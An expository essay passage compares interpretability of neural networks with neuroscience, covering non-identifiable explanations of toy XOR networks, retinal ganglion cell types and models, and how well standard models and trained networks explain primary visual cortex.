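| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If P counts as "on" from 1 upwards and Q only at 1.5, then P means "A or B", Q means "A and B", and the output is "P and not Q". If P instead counts as "on" only at 2 and Q from 0.5 upwards, then P means "A and B", Q means "A or B", and the output is "Q and not P". Both explanations are correct for every input, but they swap the roles of P and Q.

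We can distinguish the two accounts by setting one input to 1, which makes P 1, and forcing Q to 0. If P means "A or B", then P is on and Q is off, so the output should be 1. If P means "A and B", both units are off, so the output should be 0. The network gives 3, which counts as 1, so only the account in which P means "A or B" fits the result.

Méloux and colleagues used both kinds of test. In the first, they ran every possible part of their network by itself and kept the circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way to describe its units as logic gates that matched the units' activity. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network where swapping in activity from a different input always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms they tried.

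| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of descriptions for each circuit | 535.8 |
| Circuits and descriptions together | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches for the two algorithms | 159 |

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm search.

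Training a network to do several tasks at once did reduce the number of possible explanations, up to about four tasks. This resembles the suggestion that fewer crab circuits would pass if each had to work under several neuromodulators.

These are toy networks, and nobody can run such a search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues did search part of a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. The full network therefore has at least that many, provided its earlier layers contain at least one working circuit. If they contain none, the full network has none either.

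### Does it matter which explanation is right?

The totals may overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different units. A network could carry out a step in two places, as cells can have two genes for the same job, and then both explanations would be partly right. The cases in which two different algorithms pass the same test perfectly are harder to dismiss.

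This ambiguity also differs from the one in animals. Each lobster has its own set of synapses and currents, which someone could in principle measure even if they can't be inferred from its rhythm. For the fly's T4c neurons, a single measurement ruled out the wrong models. In the XOR network there is nothing left to measure, and the ambiguity appears when researchers replace a complete description with a simpler one, so more data of the same kind won't remove it.

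Stricter standards might single out one explanation of a network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and that researchers should test it in several ways. In their experiments, choosing the explanation with the fewest parts did not narrow the candidates to one. They also doubt that a unique explanation is always necessary. Physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions, without having to decide which is true.

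That comparison is reassuring only if the competing explanations make the same predictions. The two accounts of P and Q agreed on every ordinary input but disagreed as soon as someone changed Q. A researcher who wants to know what removing a part will do needs an explanation that predicts the effect correctly, and may not mind if several do. The XOR results show that we can't conclude a network uses a particular algorithm just because that algorithm fits it perfectly.

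## The retina

Neuroscientists have studied the retina, the thin sheet of neurons at the back of the eye, about as closely as any part of the nervous system. It is convenient to study because a piece of retina keeps working for hours in a dish, where researchers can project any picture onto it and record the signals that the eye would have sent to the brain. *Retinal Encoding Of Natural Scenes* (2022) describes the retina's basic layout as comparatively well understood. Researchers have been recording from the retina for more than seventy years, so their results should show what this kind of research can achieve under good conditions.

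### Layers and cell types

*Comprehensive single-cell atlas of the mouse retina* lists five classes of neuron:

- Photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals.
- Horizontal cells carry signals sideways between photoreceptors.
- Bipolar cells pass signals from the photoreceptors to the inner retina.
- Amacrine cells, which are mostly inhibitory, act on bipolar cells, ganglion cells and one another.
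- Ganglion cells add up what they receive and send spikes to the brain through the optic nerve.

The retina has about 100 million photoreceptors and one million ganglion cells (Virgili and Marre, 2025, *Retinal processing of natural scenes*), so it has to compress what it receives.

In 1953 Stephen Kuffler described ganglion cells whose receptive fields have a centre and a surround with opposite effects. An ON-centre cell fires more when light on a small central spot gets brighter, and less when the ring around it does. An OFF-centre cell does the reverse. Suppose an ON-centre cell gives the centre a weight of 1 and the surround a weight of −0.9. If the centre alone brightens by 10 units, the weighted sum rises by 10. If the whole scene brightens by 10 units, the sum rises by only 10 − 9 = 1. The cell therefore responds mainly to local differences in brightness.

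Not all ganglion cells work like this. In 2005 Carandini, Demb and colleagues, in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, estimated that the retina has 60 to 80 types of cell, including 15 to 20 types of ganglion cell. Most later counts of ganglion cells are higher:

| Year | Animal | Types of ganglion cell | Sorted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | General estimate | 15–20 | Earlier reviews |
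| 2016 | Mouse | At least 32 | Function |
| 2018 | Mouse | 40 | Gene activity |
| 2020 | Human | 12 | Gene activity |
| 2024 | Macaque | 23–32 | Function |

Virgili and Marre cite the 2016 and 2024 counts. The 2018 count comes from *Single cell transcriptome profiling of retinal ganglion cells identifies cellular subtypes*, in which Rheaume, Jereen and colleagues (2018) sorted 6,225 cells when researchers knew of 30 types.

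The human count comes from *Cell Atlas of The Human Fovea and Peripheral Retina* and is probably too low. In that atlas, 86% of ganglion cells were midget cells, which serve sharp vision, and 10% were parasol cells. Each of the other eight groups made up between 0.1% and 1.6%. A type at 0.1% would appear about once in a sample of 1,000 cells, so researchers could easily miss rarer ones. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* raises the question of whether the list of primate types is badly incomplete or primates have fewer types than mice.

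The mouse count is better supported. *Molecular signatures of retinal ganglion cells revealed through single cell profiling* gives more than 40 types whether researchers sort the cells by function or by gene activity. Similar totals don't prove that both methods group the same cells together. Still, interpretability researchers mostly lack this kind of evidence, since they choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before they train it.

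The retina also offers some support for what Olah and colleagues called universality, the idea that similar parts form in different systems. *Altered proportions of retinal cell types and distinct visual codes in rodents* divides the ganglion cells of the rodent *Rhabdomys* into 33 groups, and nearly all of the animal's retinal cell groups match a type in the mouse. *Evolution of neuronal cell classes and types in the vertebrate retina* compares 17 species and finds that rodents have relatives of midget cells, which researchers had thought only primates had. Photoreceptors vary least across species, and ganglion cells vary most.

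### The linear-nonlinear-Poisson model

The standard simple model of a ganglion cell predicts its spikes in three steps. In the version for a single spot of light, s(t) is how far the light at time t is above or below its average:

1. Linear: L(t) = k(0) × s(t) + k(1) × s(t−1) + … + k(n) × s(t−n)
2. Nonlinear: r(t) = f(L(t))
3. Poisson: the number of spikes in a short time bin is random, with an average of r(t) × the length of the bin.

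The weights k form a filter, which describes how much the light at each recent moment matters. Suppose the weights for the present and the three previous moments are 0, 3, 1 and −2, and the light at those moments was 5, 4, 2 and −3. Then L = 0 + 12 + 2 + 6 = 20. The function f works as a lookup table that turns L into a firing rate. It is needed because a cell can't fire fewer than zero spikes or more than about 400 a second.

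To find the filter, researchers show the cell white noise, light whose brightness jumps at random every 10 to 20 milliseconds, and average the stretches of light that came just before each spike. Because the jumps are independent, the average is close to zero at any delay that doesn't affect the cell, and its values at the other delays give the filter. To find f, they plot the cell's firing rate against the filter's output and fit a smooth curve.

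Carandini and colleagues modeled an ON cell from a guinea pig using 100 seconds of white noise. They tested the model on a new 2.7-second sequence, averaging the cell's responses over 20 repeats. At one moment the filter's output was about 63, which f converted to 117 spikes per second, or about 2.3 spikes per 20-millisecond bin. Over the test, the model captured 81% of the variance in the cell's response. This score is a squared correlation, so unlike explained variance as defined earlier, it would not fall if every prediction were too high by the same factor.

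That is a good result for such a simple model, but the new sequence had the same contrast and average brightness as the old one. At higher contrast a cell's filter becomes weaker and shorter, so researchers need a different filter for each contrast. In a natural scene the contrast changes constantly. Some measurements suggest that the filter adjusts within 10 to 100 milliseconds, and others suggest that it takes seconds. Sometimes f changes too.

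The model also fails when the picture varies across space. Suppose half of a receptive field's centre gets brighter by 1 and the other half darker by 1. A linear filter adds these to get 0, so the model predicts no response. But some ganglion cells receive input from bipolar cells that pass on increases and block decreases, so the total is 1 + 0 = 1 and the cell fires, whichever half gets brighter.

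Virgili and Marre describe a 2016 test of this by Maxwell Turner and Fred Rieke, who showed parasol cells a natural image and then a substitute that should produce the same response in any cell that adds up light linearly. ON parasol cells responded alike to both images, but the closely related OFF parasol cells did not, so the linear step holds only for the ON type.

Even the Poisson step is inaccurate, because it overstates how much a ganglion cell's response varies when the same stimulus is repeated. If a stimulus produces nine spikes on average, a Poisson process has a standard deviation of three spikes, while real ganglion cells have one of about one spike. Carandini and colleagues were surprised that so few researchers had tried to predict the retina's response to a natural movie.

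### What the retina computes

Other researchers used specially designed stimuli and found that the retina does far more than detect local contrast. Tim Gollisch and Markus Meister reviewed the retina's computations in *Eye smarter than scientists believed* (2010).

One of these is motion anticipation. When a bar moves steadily across the retina, the peak of activity among the ganglion cells shifts forward, towards the bar's leading edge. Without this shift, the activity would trail behind the bar because the retina takes time to respond. A delay of 50 milliseconds would put the activity 0.05 millimetres behind an image moving at 1 millimetre per second. The proposed explanation for the shift is that delayed inhibition quietens the cells that the bar has already passed.

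Some ganglion cells also respond to an omitted flash. If a light flashes regularly and then stops, these cells fire a burst at a fixed delay after the next flash was due. If that delay is 150 milliseconds, the burst comes 250 milliseconds after the last flash when the flashes are 100 milliseconds apart, and 275 milliseconds after it when they are 125 milliseconds apart. A cell that reacted to the end of the sequence alone would fire after the same interval in both cases.

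Researchers have explained one computation, direction selectivity, down to the synapse. Some ganglion cells fire strongly when something moves in one direction and hardly at all when it moves the opposite way. Horace Barlow and Richard Hill described these cells in 1963. Their selectivity depends on starburst amacrine cells, whose branches spread out from the cell body in all directions. Each branch responds most to motion from the cell body towards the branch's tip, where it releases an inhibitory chemical. A ganglion cell that prefers rightward motion gets most of its inhibition from branches that point left, so leftward motion cancels most of the cell's excitation, while rightward motion causes little inhibition and lets the cell fire.

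This explanation resembles the one for curve units in InceptionV1, in that the pattern of connections accounts for what the cell or unit responds to. The retina also shows that the effect of an ablation can depend on the stimulus. Starburst cells inhibit one another as well as the ganglion cells. Virgili and Marre cite a 2016 study in which the ON pathway stayed direction-selective without these mutual connections when the bar moved over a plain background, but needed them when the background was noisy. A researcher who tested only plain backgrounds would have concluded that the connections contribute nothing to direction selectivity.

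### Neural networks as models of the retina

Researchers then trained artificial networks on recordings to predict the retina's responses to natural scenes. McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, recorded the responses of tiger salamander ganglion cells to photographs that jittered as if the eye were moving. They trained a convolutional network, in which units of the same type repeat across the image with the same weights. Accuracy improved with each added layer up to three, then levelled off.

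The network predicted the cells' responses almost as well as their variability allowed, and much better than linear-nonlinear models did. Although it had about 150,000 parameters, compared with about 4,000 for the simpler models, it did better with 25 minutes of training data than a linear-nonlinear model did with 60. When both were trained only on white noise, the network also predicted responses to natural scenes better.

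Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) later used a similar network, with eight types of unit in each of its first two layers, in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*. The network again came close to the noise ceiling, though they estimated that ceiling from only five to ten repeats and expect it to rise with more. They left out cells that responded unreliably. Of the 26 that remained, 17 were of one fast OFF type and only one was an ON cell, so the result covers a small part of the retina's variety of cells.

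When shown the artificial stimuli from earlier experiments, the trained network reproduced motion anticipation, the response to an omitted flash and several other effects, although it had been trained only on jittered photographs. Networks trained on white noise did not respond to the omitted flash. No version trained on photographs could distinguish an object's motion from the motion of the whole scene, but networks trained on films of swimming fish could. A model can learn only the computations that its training images require, which is a reason for caution when drawing conclusions about a language model from any set of test prompts.

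### Do the network's units match real neurons?

The network had received no information about interneurons, the cells between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared its units with 43 interneurons they had recorded in other salamander retinas (7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could have been either). They showed the network the same white noise they had shown those retinas and, for each interneuron, looked for the unit whose activity was most correlated with the cell's.

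Picking the best of 16 unit types at many positions is bound to produce some good matches, so the researchers also found the best match for each recorded neuron among the other recorded neurons. The network's units matched about as well as those neurons did. Networks that started from different random weights also learned much the same units, whereas the features that sparse autoencoders learn often differ from one starting point to another. An untrained network would be a useful control, because its units also respond to small patches of the image.

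Even so, a high correlation doesn't mean that a unit corresponds to a particular cell. The salamander retina has more types of interneuron than the network has types of unit. A unit in the network can excite some targets and inhibit others, which most retinal neurons can't. Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't claim that each layer corresponds to one class of cell.

They also calculated how much each type of unit contributed to a response. They multiplied the unit's filtered input by the firing rate's sensitivity to that input, averaged as the picture fades in from plain grey to full strength. For example, suppose one unit excites a ganglion cell by 6, another inhibits it by 2, and the cell subtracts a threshold of 1 and can't go below zero. It fires at 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. The net input passes the threshold a quarter of the way through the fade, so the cell's sensitivity is 0 before that point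 and 1 after it, which averages to 0.75. The contributions are 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 and −2 × 0.75 = −1.5, which add up to 3. Attribution graphs for language models serve a similar purpose.

### Two explanations of the omitted flash

For the omitted flash, this analysis pointed to three types of unit in the first layer: two OFF types and an ON type whose response swings one way and then the other. As the flashes speed up, the balance between two of these types changes, which shifts the timing of the burst. A model with only these three pathways reproduced the main features of the effect. Maheswaranathan and colleagues offered this mechanism as a hypothesis about types of bipolar cell.

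Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells is mediated by dynamical inhibitory synapses*, found a different result in mice, where the timing of the burst depended on amacrine cells that inhibit others with glycine. Before they blocked these cells with a drug, each extra millisecond between flashes delayed the burst by 1.13 milliseconds, close to the 1 millisecond that a true prediction requires. With the drug, each extra millisecond delayed it by only 0.07 milliseconds. The 12 cells still fired when the flashes stopped, but the timing barely depended on when the next flash was due.

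They attribute the timing to a synapse that weakens with use. Fast flashes leave it little time to recover, so it inhibits the ganglion cell weakly and delays the burst only slightly. Slow flashes let it recover, so the delay is longer. The drug experiment shows that inhibition is necessary for the timing. The weakening synapse comes from a simulation, though the simulation also predicted that the timing would be accurate only after enough flashes, and the researchers confirmed that prediction.

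Virgili and Marre treat the case as an example of a network that reproduces an effect but suggests the wrong mechanism. Marre has some stake in this, because he is also an author of the mouse study. The two groups studied different animals, and both pathways might matter in each. But the network could not have used a weakening synapse to get the timing right, because its weights stay fixed while it runs. This is another case of non-identifiability, and here too an intervention helped narrow the explanations.

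### The retina against the tests of understanding

The best networks predict the retina's responses well for the kinds of picture they were trained on. Carandini and colleagues set a higher standard. They say we know what the visual system does when we can predict its response to any stimulus. Virgili and Marre report that accuracy often drops when researchers test a model on a new kind of picture, and they think one cause is that current networks don't adapt as a real retina does. Researchers also disagree about how much feedback connections matter. *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes via convolutional recurrent neural networks* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2021) concludes that they play a key role with moving scenes, but McIntosh's group had found that adding them made little difference to accuracy on its jittered photographs.

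A network can also help researchers design experiments. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes using a model to search for the stimulus that would most excite each mouse ganglion cell. Virgili and Marre say this method revealed that one type of cell, usually suppressed by contrast, compares green with ultraviolet light. They add that such a search can find different stimuli depending on where it starts, so the most exciting stimulus may not sum up what a cell does.

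At Marr's level of computation, the main proposal is efficient coding, the theory that the retina sends as much information as it can within limits on noise and spikes. The theory explains centre-surround receptive fields, the split into ON and OFF cells, and why OFF cells are often smaller and more numerous. Jack Lindsey, Surya Ganguli and Stephane Deny (2018), in *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code with a deep network simulation*, provide related evidence from networks trained to classify images. Centre-surround receptive fields appeared when the early layers had very few units, much as the optic nerve has a limited number of fibres. When the early layers had many more units than pixels, their units instead responded most strongly to edges at particular angles.

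But efficient coding doesn't explain why there are so many types of ganglion cell. An older idea is that each type serves one behaviour. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues matched four types of cell in the frog to four behaviours, including one type that responds to small dark spots resembling bugs. This scheme doesn't fit other animals as neatly. In mice, for example, one type of OFF cell helps detect an approaching predator and also responds when the same image returns after an eye movement. Virgili and Marre suggest studying one natural task at a time, such as hunting crickets, and asking how much each type of cell contributes to it. They accept that some types may make sense only when several tasks are considered together. For primates, according to *Retinal Ganglion Cells*, researchers have inferred the functions of all but the major types from other animals.

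The replacement test matters in practice to people who have lost their photoreceptors. A retinal prosthesis uses electrodes to stimulate the surviving neurons. *Stimulation Strategies for Improving the Resolution of Retinal Prostheses* describes an experiment in which electrical pulses made ON parasol cells in macaque retinas fire with the same timing as they did in response to light. Researchers did something similar with one type of cell in cats. Researchers don't yet know whether it would work for midget cells, which are far more numerous. ON parasol cells made up only 4% of ganglion cells in the human atlas.

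Electrodes cause some of the difficulty, so a poor prosthesis doesn't prove that we misunderstand the retina. A pulse can make a ganglion cell fire directly within 5 milliseconds, but it can also excite neurons in the preceding layer, which may add unwanted spikes up to 70 milliseconds later. Copying spikes that a healthy retina has already produced doesn't require a theory of how the retina produced them. To show a person something new, a prosthesis would need a model that converts the image into the right spikes for each cell, and researchers can't fit that model to the person's own responses to light if the photoreceptors are gone.

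## The primary visual cortex

Ganglion cells send spikes to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), deep in the brain, which relays signals to the primary visual cortex, or V1. Neuroscientists have recorded from V1 since the 1950s, and for much of that time they have had a model of its neurons short enough to write in a line or two. Yet in 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that about 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained.

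### Simple and complex cells

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel first tried to excite neurons in the cat's cortex by projecting spots onto a screen from glass slides. As *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) recounts, spots strongly excite ganglion cells, but few cortical neurons responded much to them. Hubel, Wiesel and others found that most V1 neurons respond strongly to edges, long bars or gratings (striped patterns) of the right angle and width.

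Hubel and Wiesel called some of these neurons simple cells. Carandini and colleagues quote their definition, which has four parts:

- The receptive field divides into separate excitatory and inhibitory regions.
- Light adds up within each region.
- The two kinds of region oppose each other.
- A map of the regions predicts the response to spots of various shapes, still or moving.

A neuron that failed any of the criteria for a simple cell was classed as a complex cell. Complex cells also prefer bars at one angle, but they respond to both light and dark bars, and their excitatory and inhibitory regions overlap. Researchers who use these definitions find about equal numbers of simple and complex cells.

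Hubel and Wiesel also proposed how simple cells get their preferred angle. In their model, several LGN cells whose round receptive fields lie in a row all excite the same cortical neuron. A bar of light along the row covers every centre at once and makes the neuron fire, while a bar across the row covers only one or two. They thought that complex cells take input from several simple cells with the same preferred angle. The curve units in InceptionV1 get their preferences in much the same way, from simpler units lined up along the curve.

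David Tolhurst, in his part of the review by Carandini and colleagues, points out a problem with the definition of a simple cell. If a map of a neuron's receptive field fails to predict its responses, the neuron is by definition complex, so no evidence could ever show that the map fails for simple cells. Many neurons also fall between the two types, and some researchers suspect that the types form one continuous range.

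### The standard model

By the 1990s, neuroscientists had extended the linear-nonlinear model of ganglion cells into a standard model of V1. For a simple cell it has three steps:

1. Filter: L = the brightness at each point × the weight at that point, added up. The weights form parallel light and dark stripes at one angle.
2. Nonlinearity: E = L² if L is positive, and 0 otherwise.
3. Normalisation: response = E ÷ (c + the total of E over all neurons that look at the same part of the scene), where c is a constant.

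David Heeger proposed the third step, normalisation, in 1992 to explain responses that a filter can't. For example, a grating at right angles to a cell's preferred angle produces no response by itself, but it weakens the response to a preferred grating shown at the same time. Suppose c is 4 and the preferred grating gives the cell an E of 16, with a total of 16 over all the neurons. The response is 16/(4 + 16) = 0.8. Adding the second grating leaves this cell's E at 16 but excites its neighbours and raises the total to 32, so the response falls to 16/36, or about 0.44. Normalisation also explains why responses level off at high contrast. When the preferred grating is shown alone, doubling its contrast doubles L and multiplies E by four, but the response rises only from 0.8 to 64/68, or about 0.94.

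Heeger's model assumed that neurons inhibit one another. By 2005 some of its supporters had come to favour a different mechanism, in which the synapses from the LGN weaken with use, but they kept more or less the same arithmetic. In Marr's terms, they had revised the physical implementation while keeping the algorithm.

Complex cells need a different first step, because one filter would tell a light bar from a dark one. The energy model, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen published in 1985, uses two:

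response = (k₁ · s)² + (k₂ · s)²

Here s is the picture, k₁ and k₂ are filters with the same angle and stripe width, and the dot means multiplying point by point and adding up the results. The stripes of k₂ are a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) out of step with those of k₁. If a grating gives filter outputs of 3 and 4, the response is 3² + 4² = 25. Moving the grating sideways might change the outputs to 5 and 0, which also gives 25. Swapping light and dark in the original grating changes the outputs to −3 and −4, and the response is still 25. The cell's response therefore depends on the angle and width of the stripes but not on their exact position.

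There is good evidence for the energy model in cats. Researchers showed cats thousands of pictures and looked for patterns shared by the pictures that came just before a complex cell's spikes. Most cells had two such patterns, which looked like the receptive fields of simple cells and were about 90 degrees out of phase. The patterns also predicted each cell's preferred angle to within 3.6 degrees on average. But Carandini and colleagues note that this agreement is not entirely surprising, because the method looks for exactly the kind of squared term that the energy model contains. In monkeys, the same method found more patterns, including some that reduced the response. Even in cats, the two patterns predicted responses to complicated pictures much less accurately than the cells' variability allowed.

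### The missing 85 per cent

The estimate multiplies the share of V1's neurons that researchers had adequately studied by the share of those neurons' responses that models could explain. In his slides, Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, gives the following figures for neurons that researchers miss:

- 5–10% because their spikes are small and hard to detect
- 5–10% because they seem not to respond to pictures
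- 50–60% because they rarely fire

These add up to between 60% and 80%. Allowing for some overlap, Olshausen generously estimated that researchers had studied 40% of the neurons. For those neurons, standard models explained 30% to 40% of the variance in responses to natural scenes. The models therefore explained 12% to 16% of the total (0.4 × 0.3 to 0.4 × 0.4), leaving roughly 85% unexplained.

The second factor is ambiguous. Carandini and colleagues report that one model predicted about 20% of the total variance of V1 responses, and that another predicted about 40% of the explainable variance, which excludes trial-to-trial noise. With the 20% figure, the unexplained share would be 92%. The multiplication also counts every neglected neuron as completely unexplained, so the estimate is best read as a measure of how little had been tested. If the standard model worked equally well for the neglected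 neurons, the unexplained share would be 60–70%.

Olshausen and Field blamed five problems.

A researcher who advances an electrode until it picks up an active neuron will get a biased sample, because neurons that rarely fire are easy to miss. Olshausen illustrates this with firing rates that follow an exponential distribution, in which most neurons fire slowly and a few fire fast. If the average is one spike per second, only 37% of neurons fire faster than that, and they average two spikes per second. A researcher who notices only these neurons will miss most of the population and overestimate the average firing rate by a factor of two. Estimates of the brain's energy use suggest that the true average in primate cortex is about one spike per second or less, but many published studies report background rates well above that.

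**Biased stimuli.** The bars, spots and gratings used to test V1 neurons are a tiny sample of what an animal can see. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, so nobody can try them all. V1 neurons are not linear, so their responses to a few simple pictures need not predict the rest, as they would in a linear system.

A tidy story is easier to publish, so researchers tend to show where a theory fits, and this biases theories of V1. Olshausen and Field doubted that V1 neurons are edge detectors, because computer vision researchers had failed to find even the outline of an object with edge-detecting filters.

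Signals from the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) arrive in layer 4, but fewer than 5% of the excitatory inputs to neurons there come from the LGN. Most of the others come from elsewhere in the cortex. In one study of 122 neurons, adding a texture around the receptive field reduced responses by 34% on average.

**Ecological deviance** is Olshausen and Field's name for the failure of models on natural scenes. A linear model of LGN neurons predicts nearly every burst of activity, and its errors are mostly in the size of the bursts. For V1 neurons, however, models miss some bursts entirely and predict others that do not occur. Olshausen and Field took this as a sign that small corrections to the models would not be enough.

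### A defence of the standard model

Tolhurst was more optimistic in the same review. He argued that the linear receptive field's failures are a problem for people who want to model V1 in a few lines of elegant code, but need not mean that neurophysiologists have failed to understand the visual cortex. Several known nonlinearities account for much of the error, and he saw no reason to think that the rest comes from some dramatically different behaviour.

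His evidence came from ferrets shown 500 photographs of natural scenes for a tenth of a second each. For one simple cell, the predictions of a purely linear filter correlated with the real responses at 0.73, and the photograph that excited the cell most contained the border that the filter predicted, though with light and dark reversed. But this was the best-predicted cell in the study, and the filter accounted for only about half of the variance in its responses (0.73² = 0.53). The photographs also did not move, whereas Olshausen and Field's worst cases came from moving scenes.

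The two sides also disagreed about method. One side favoured fitting a model to simple pictures and using natural scenes only to test it. Its supporters cite Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked out the equations of the nerve impulse by holding a cell's voltage at chosen levels and probably would not have found them by imitating the cell's natural input. The other side argued that experiments with gratings may never show what neurons specialised for natural scenes do. Nobody could settle this in 2005, because no one seemed to have built a model with all the known nonlinearities and tested it on natural movies. Interpretability researchers face a similar choice between short artificial prompts and ordinary text.

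### Recording without choosing the neurons

Eight years later, Köster and Olshausen (2013), in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, tried to avoid the first two biases. They lowered probes with 32 recording sites through all the layers of V1 in anaesthetised cats, showed the cats natural movies lasting 8 to 30 minutes, and analysed whatever the probes picked up. They then tested how well models could predict whether a neuron would fire in each 20-millisecond interval.

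They scored each model by how often it would rate a moment with a spike above a moment without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Most of the 103 cells stayed close to 0.5. A flexible model that made few assumptions about the shape of the receptive field beat the linear filter on 94 cells, though usually not by much. They called a cell visually responsive if its score was above 0.6, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary:

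| Layer of V1 | Visually responsive cells |
|---|---|
| 2/3 | 44% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 6 | 8% |

A low score can mean that the neuron hardly responds to the movie, or that it responds in a way the model can't describe. To separate the two, Köster and Olshausen showed one 30-second clip 60 times and used each neuron's average response to predict its response to a showing left out of the average. Every session included cells whose responses were predicted by this method but not by the receptive-field models. Those cells are the evidence against the standard model, since they did respond to the movie.

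The sample was biased, though. Köster and Olshausen kept only cells that fired more than once a second on average, which excluded many of the quiet neurons Olshausen had been worried about. The animals were anaesthetised, and the responsiveness of the whole cortex drifted over a few minutes. The models also covered only a small patch around the receptive field, so they could not capture the effects of context.

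The Allen Institute for Brain Science carried out a far larger survey in awake mice. It covered more than 63,000 neurons in six areas of visual cortex, four layers and 14 genetically modified lines of mice, according to *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*. Saskia de Vries and others published the main results in 2020, which Technology Networks reported under the title *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*. De Vries said earlier studies weren't a mistake, but the cells they described "turn out to be a very small fraction of all neurons in the cortex". Researchers already knew that less specific, more variable neurons existed, but hadn't expected them to be the majority.

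This supports the suspicion about sampling, with some reservations. The figure covers six areas, not just V1, and a mouse's visual cortex differs from a cat's or a monkey's. Older experimenters also adjusted each picture to suit the neuron they had found, whereas researchers running a survey have to use the same pictures for thousands of neurons, so some neurons that look unresponsive might have responded to a picture tuned for them.

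### Rerunning the calculation

Models have improved a great deal since 2005. By 2017, convolutional networks trained on recordings had outperformed the standard model. Du and colleagues' 2025 study of mouse V1 gives figures for both factors in Olshausen and Field's calculation. About 49% of the recorded neurons responded reliably enough to analyse, and the mouse rows of the table give the share of explainable variance that the study's two models captured in those neurons.

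| Animal and model | Share of neurons | Share of variance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly cats and monkeys, standard models (2005) | 0.4 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.12–0.16 |
| Mouse, linear-nonlinear model (2025) | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Mouse, convolutional network (2025) | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

On the new data, the old kind of model again leaves 85% unexplained, and the network leaves 64%. The match with 2005 is partly coincidence, because the two calculations differ in almost every respect. The mice saw still photographs, and responses to those are easier to predict than responses to movies. The microscope recorded a fluorescent signal of activity, and only from excitatory neurons. The first factor was a guess in 2005 about neurons that nobody had recorded, whereas in 2025 it is the share of recorded neurons that gave repeatable responses. Some of the other recorded neurons may serve some function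 other than vision, in which case no model of vision should be expected to explain them. Still, the second and third rows use the same neurons and pictures, so the gain from 0.31 to 0.73 is a fair measure of how much the older model left out.

A high score on photographs is also weak evidence that a model will do well on other kinds of picture, and the retina models often did worse when the type of picture changed. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, addressed this problem with a foundation model, a large model that people train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. They trained it on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice watching natural videos. It needed little extra training to predict the responses of neurons in a new mouse, and it also predicted responses to patterns of noise and to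 moving dots. This is a step towards the standard Carandini and colleagues set, which is to predict responses to arbitrary stimuli, though it was tested on only a few new kinds, far short of that range.

The model also works with MICrONS, a map of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, published the same month. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue for electron microscopy, researchers recorded the activity of around 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. The worm and fly maps had no recordings from the same animal, so this was the first chance to compare what so many cortical neurons respond to with how they connect.

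*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, published in February 2026, used the foundation model to estimate how much a picture can change before a neuron stops responding to it. In the upper layers of V1, neurons tolerated more change than the neurons that sent them signals. Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that complex cells take their input from simple ones predicts a difference in this direction. The estimates depend on how accurately the model predicts those neurons' responses, and the wiring data came from one mouse.

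### Is better prediction better understanding?

The philosopher Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists have given up some understanding to get these predictions. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, by which scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. The standard model passes this test, because anyone who understands normalisation can tell without working out any numbers that a second grating will weaken the response. A person generally has to run a trained network to learn what it predicts for the same two gratings.

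She gives two reasons for the difference. Nobody can write down a large trained network's learned function in a form people can reason about, and the network's units don't correspond to parts of the brain, so it doesn't show how a neuron produces its response. The older models at least suggested a wiring diagram. They also let researchers ask why a neuron would compute one function rather than another. One possible answer is that the function lets it send more information with fewer spikes.

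Chirimuuta argues that people could use a model to predict every response correctly and still not know why the responses occur. She is replying to the objection that such a model has answered the question and lacks only a feeling of comprehension. Her argument seems right about the original networks, but the trade-off between prediction and understanding may be less fixed than her two examples (visual cortex and the decoding of arm movements) suggest, and she accepts that new mathematics could change it. Du and colleagues found that two convolutional layers were enough for good predictions in both mouse and monkey V1. They then fitted a separate small network, or "minimodel", to each neuron with little loss of accuracy, and a person has a better chance of understanding a network that small.

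As with the retina, a network can help researchers choose which pictures to show an animal even if they don't understand how the network works, but they then have to learn how the cortex works from those experiments.

### Sparse coding

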